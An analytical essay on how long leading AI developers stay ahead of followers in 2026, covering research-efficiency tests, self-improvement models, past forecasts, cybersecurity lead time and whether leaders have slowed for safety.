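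The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its exact score means little, although Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more. The tasks also have quick, clear scoring, which frontier research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They also classified 540 of the models' official submissions, along with human submissions, and found no components in either group that were new to the literature.

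TasteVal also supports the claim that chips make a good model more useful for research. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. A follower with an equally good model but fewer chips might have to use a lower setting or run fewer copies.

### When does faster research keep getting faster?

A one-off speed-up in AI research would widen the leader's lead, but a self-reinforcing one could create a lead that followers never close. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Eth (2025) examine whether better AI software could keep accelerating its own improvement without new hardware. The answer depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

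Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much of it per month. Then:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. This affects leads even between equally matched developers. A follower that stays four months behind is a third of a doubling behind at first, when a doubling takes a year. If r is 2, the fifth doubling takes only three months, so by then the follower is more than a full doubling behind. If r is 0.5, the third doubling takes four years, so by then the follower is only a twelfth of a doubling behind.

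Cunningham and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question in *The economics of recursive self-improvement*. In their model, as Jaffe and Sherburn describe it, progress in methods sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises effective research effort by about 17%. They estimate a rise of only about 9%, based on the speed-ups developers report. That estimate leaves out gains from choosing better experiments. On TasteVal, efficiency has recently doubled every 4.6 ECI points, so each point makes experimental compute go about 16% further.

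With that added, a fully automated laboratory would pass the threshold under most of the model's plausible settings. A laboratory that still spent a third of its research budget on people would pass under only about half, and under none once experiments took more than roughly 30% of spending. Real companies are closer to the second case, because they still employ many researchers and use most of their compute for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

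The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, is more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's work that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Extrapolating research skill gives July or September 2027, while extrapolating the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

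This forecast changed very quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's timelines had shortened only slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Even the group's most aggressive forecast then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Changing a forecast after such a surprise is reasonable, but the new dates depend heavily on one partly redacted study and on a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong.

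### What could keep the gap from growing?

A shortage of chips for experiments would limit how much AI speeds up research. In Cotra's simple model, researchers who work ten times as fast improve methods only about three times as fast, because they still have to wait for results. But the shortage would hurt followers more. A leader with ten times a follower's chips, and a model that uses each hour of experiments four times as well, has a fortyfold advantage in experiments. The fourfold figure is roughly the ratio between Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 on TasteVal, though results from that test, which uses single chips, may not carry over to a large cluster.

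Diminishing returns are a more serious reason to doubt that a lead would grow. The leader has to find new methods, while a follower can reuse methods the leader has already shown to work. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, the leader will slow down first. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against an early slowdown, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The lack of new components on TasteVal suggests that models have so far mostly sped up known kinds of research.

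Followers also get research help from their own models. GLM-5.3, released in August, chose experiments as efficiently as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about a month older, and anyone can run it. GLM-5.3 was still less efficient than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was already selling in May. If followers always get the same speed-up as the leader a few months later, the lag stays constant in months, as in the first numerical example. The gap in capability can still grow if each new model brings a larger speed-up than the one before. To keep that gap from growing, followers would need help from AI sooner than their own models can provide it. They could get it by buying access to a leader's model, which gives the leader another reason to keep its best research model to itself.

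Theft could end the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a model that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the weights. A follower that stole the weights would still need chips to run the model, but its model would be as good as the leader's.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Their argument is mostly about the wider economy, so it doesn't rule out a growing lead for a few laboratories, whose staff can adopt new tools quickly.

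They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Research includes open-ended tasks, such as choosing which problems are worth solving. METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks, and TasteVal gives every model a problem to work on, so neither measures how well AI makes that choice. The choice is harder to score, and so probably harder to train into a model. Anthropic built a test of this kind of judgment from 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If people still choose the direction of research, they may limit how far a leader can pull ahead.

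### What a growing lead would look like in the data

If a lead began to grow, the gap in index points and the forward-looking lag would rise first. The backward-looking lag might fall for several months, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November doesn't rule out that the lead is already growing.

If Anthropic and Moonshot kept improving at the rates scaling01 estimated, 25 and 14 ECI points a year, the American lead over China would grow from 5 points in July 2026 to roughly 10 in January 2027 and 16 by that July. A 10-point lead could still be part of the usual cycle, because the gap was about 9 points in November 2025 and then narrowed. A 16-point lead would be hard to explain that way, especially if it remained after a major Chinese release.

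A widening gap in research skill would be an earlier sign. In early 2026, the best American model on TasteVal, GPT-5.2, was about 3.1 times as efficient as Kimi K2.5. By autumn, Opus 5.5 was 3.9 times as efficient as GLM-5.3. The uncertainty intervals are too wide to show a clear change, and the test didn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the leader's research is speeding up more than the followers', this ratio should keep rising as both sides release new models.

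All of these signs could appear late. If a leader uses its strongest model only for its own research, outsiders won't see the effect until it releases something built with that model's help. Measurements like METR's would show the effect sooner, but they would have to cover several companies, including at least one follower.

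## What was a lead expected to buy, and what has it bought?

People who wanted the United States to build a lead in AI hoped for one to two years, long enough to pause for safety work and stay ahead. The public leads of 2026 lasted only months. They brought the leaders tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and gave software developers some time to fix security flaws before anyone could download a model that was good at exploiting them. Leaders have also delayed some releases, but there is no public sign that any of them has slowed its research.

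### The plan to build a lead and spend it

Aschenbrenner set out the plan most fully in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far smarter than any human. During that period, a developer might have to stop for six months to make sure it could control its models, or move much of its computing power to safety research. A healthy lead would let it "'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary, to get safety right". He thought a two-year lead would be healthy, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

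He expected any early treaty with China to fail, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

Dario Amodei has argued for something similar. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he proposes that democracies combine "robust military superiority" with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support them. In *The urgency of interpretability*, Amodei (2025) called for a "security buffer" to give researchers time to learn what happens inside AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. A summary of the essay, *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of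 Interpretability*, puts the buffer at an extra one to two years.

His company later adopted a similar target. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued in May that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It also warned that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing.

The plan works only if the lead exists, lasts long enough for the safety work, and leaves its holder free to slow down. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that a lead can last, arguing that rivals would copy advanced AI as they copied the atomic bomb, which America alone had for only four years. But four years is twice the lead Aschenbrenner asked for, so the comparison does little to weaken his plan. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the whole strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary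 to America's own security interests.

### How have the forecasts held up?

"We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", a memo by a Google engineer that leaked in May 2023, argued that open-source developers were quickly catching up with both companies and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. The claim about catching up is hard to grade because the memo gave no lag or deadline. Part of the evidence was also weak, since it came from cheap imitations of ChatGPT, which Gudibande and colleagues soon found had mainly copied its style. Followers did get much closer over the next two years. The claim about customers was wrong, since they have paid a great deal for closed models that were only months ahead.

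Aschenbrenner predicted nearly the opposite a year later. In Situational Awareness he wrote that "we should expect far more divergence ahead" between companies, countries, and closed and open models, probably within a couple of years. Two years later, in June 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind on Epoch AI's main measure, so the divergence had not happened, at least in public models.

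However, unless American companies improved their security, he expected China to steal their methods and match them. Together, the two forecasts cover almost any outcome, so they are hard to grade. His most specific claim was that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and he named reinforcement learning as a likely source. Seven months later, DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models, the kind of breakthrough he was worried about, but there is no public evidence that it stole the method. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls had replaced the security response he expected.

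In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 succeeded because of a temporary "crossover point", when reinforcement learning was new and still cheap enough for several companies to build good reasoning models. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as the leaders spent hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on reinforcement learning. He set no deadline, but nearly two years later Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax all make reasoning models that compete with recent American ones. His forecast was wrong, although the leaders' extra spending may explain why followers still struggle with the longest tasks.

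Amodei made a larger claim in the same essay. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips by then, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this only a possibility, and it can't be judged yet because 2027 has not started.

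Amodei's estimate from May 2026 is easier to check because he gave a number of months. Asked about AI-enabled cyberattacks after the launch of Mythos Preview, he guessed that other AI laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He said the world had roughly that long to fix the flaws Mythos was finding.

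Three months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. These were Z.ai's own results, and Fable's safeguards against cybersecurity requests may have lowered Fable's score. Epoch AI's broader measure put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, at the low end of Amodei's range. The British institute's July estimate of four to seven months was mostly below that range. His guess was about right or slightly too long as an estimate of the lag, but he used it to forecast how much time was left, and measurements of past lags can't confirm that forecast.

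He may have overestimated the lead over American rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* repeated reports that OpenAI was about six months from a comparable model. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month that Mythos Preview came out, and Lichtenberg notes that it did almost as well in a British government test of a complete cyberattack.

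Anson Ho's forecast has the longest to run. He wrote for Epoch AI in April 2026 that "it's unlikely that the gap will narrow much" between the United States and China over the next two to three years, because export controls and slow domestic production would limit China's supply of chips. Kimi K3 seemed to be evidence against this in July, but the gap had narrowed and widened before, and the forecast runs until at least April 2028. Ho didn't say how much narrowing would count as "much", so people could still disagree then about whether he was right.

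### Why customers pay for a few months

By August 2026, Anthropic had more than $65 billion in annualised revenue, according to SemiAnalysis, while open-weight models were only months behind. One reason is that a few months can decide whether a model is able to do a job at all. METR measures models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete about half the time. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open models are 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

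2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks of up to eight hours, only closed models can do tasks of eight to twelve hours, and neither can do longer ones. These boundaries are rough, and they count a task as doable if a model succeeds half the time, which is not good enough for much paid work. Still, a company with a ten-hour task has a reason to pay for the leading model, and the leader will usually release its next model before a follower matches the current one.

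The software around a model also matters. SemiAnalysis thinks people preferred Claude Opus 4.5 to the higher-scoring GPT-5.2 because Anthropic had put more effort into the program that lets the model use files and tools. It gives a similar reason for its staff preferring Fable 5 to Kimi K3.

Customers also pay for trust and convenience. Mozilla notes that closed providers usually include security certification, compliance with American health-privacy rules and an option not to retain customer data. In its survey with the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers' most common complaints about open models were the cost of infrastructure (27%) and worries about security, privacy or compliance (26%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Companies would probably keep paying for these services even if open models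 were just as capable, so the leaders' revenue overstates the value of their lead.

A lot of other work is going to cheaper open models. In September, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek overtook Google in August as the company receiving the most requests, and eight of the ten models that handled the most text were open-weight. Ho cautions that OpenRouter's figures are misleading because most Claude users don't go through it. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

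These figures don't show that the leaders are losing customers. Requests to Google's models on OpenRouter tripled over the year while requests to DeepSeek's grew nearly 13-fold, so the followers may mostly be taking new work. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both kinds of model, which suggests that many use the cheap kind for routine tasks and the expensive kind for difficult ones.

Large revenues don't necessarily mean profits, either. Ho wrote in April that research costs were the main reason AI companies weren't yet profitable. A leader has to keep paying those costs because each new model's advantage soon disappears. This makes it harder for the leader to slow down, which the plan requires it to do.

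### How much time do defenders get?

In cybersecurity, a lead has given defenders some of the time its advocates hoped for. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April let dozens of organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, look for flaws in their own software first. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Mozilla fixed all 271 before releasing the next version of Firefox. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025.

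Mozilla's experience was probably better than most. Amodei said in May that Anthropic had found tens of thousands of flaws and that developers had fixed only a small fraction of them. The time available to fix them was also shrinking. The British institute found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in cyber skills for most of 2025, but only four to seven by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Open-weight models matter most here because their users can remove any safeguards. Even with its safeguards in place, Kimi K3 helped with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

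Fixing a flaw also creates a risk, because an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't updated. This used to be slow work for specialists. Anthropic gives the example of the 2017 WannaCry attack, which came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. A 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant found that attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

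By October, GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, could do this kind of work. Epoch AI gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 per release, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The two tests were different, so the four months between them don't measure the lag. In a real campaign, attackers would also have to find victims, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

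Even so, the Firefox test shows a limit to what a lead can do for defenders. A few months' lead helps them clear a backlog of old flaws before attackers get an equally good model. After that, every new fix starts another race to update users' software before attackers exploit the flaw, and developers can win only by getting updates out faster. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said alongside Amodei in May that people used to have a week or two to install a fix and now had "like minutes".

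### Is three to eight months enough for safety work?

Advocates of a lead wanted one to two years, but most of the overall lags measured in 2026 were between three and eight months. A six-month pause would cut a 24-month lead to 18 months, and an eight-month lead to the two months that Aschenbrenner thought left no margin. A leader that started three months ahead would end the pause three months behind.

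That arithmetic is probably too pessimistic about China. The forward-looking lag is what matters during a pause, and scaling01 put it at about eleven months for Mythos Preview. A leader's unreleased models may give it even more time, and followers may slow down if they have nothing new to imitate.

Moving compute to safety research would cost less of the lead than a complete pause. Under the earlier formula, with effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, a leader that diverted half its compute would lose:

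ln 2 ÷ ln 13.5 = 0.27 years, or about three months

This loss would happen only once if the leader's remaining compute kept growing at the same rate. It would be larger if running fewer experiments also slowed the discovery of new methods, which seems likely. The leader could absorb the loss with an eight-month lead but not with a three-month one.

The greater difficulty for any one company is its American competitors. If Amodei was right that they were one to three months behind Anthropic, Anthropic would lose its place at the front during a six-month pause, whatever China did. The plan treats democracies as a single side, but the lead belongs to several companies competing for the same customers and investors. They would all have to slow down together, by agreement or under government orders. Aschenbrenner's answer was that the US government would take over the leading laboratories, but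 that has not happened.

A few months is long enough for companies to test a model before releasing it, and for software developers to fix many of the flaws the model finds. It is much less likely to be long enough for researchers to learn how to understand and control a new kind of AI, which is what Aschenbrenner and Amodei mainly wanted the time for.

### Has any leader slowed down?

Leading AI companies have delayed releases several times. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure about the model's safety and did not want to start a race. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT then started one, and Amodei said the delay "had real commercial consequences". In 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, then waited about two months before selling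 a model of that class to the public, with safeguards added. OpenAI delayed Astra in August despite having close competitors, so a company evidently doesn't need a long lead to wait a few weeks.

In each case the company delayed selling a model. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to be able to delay building the next one, or to spend much of its compute on safety instead. No leading company has announced doing either. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the policies safety advocates had supported so far, including transparency laws and chip export controls, "are not enough". By October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier.
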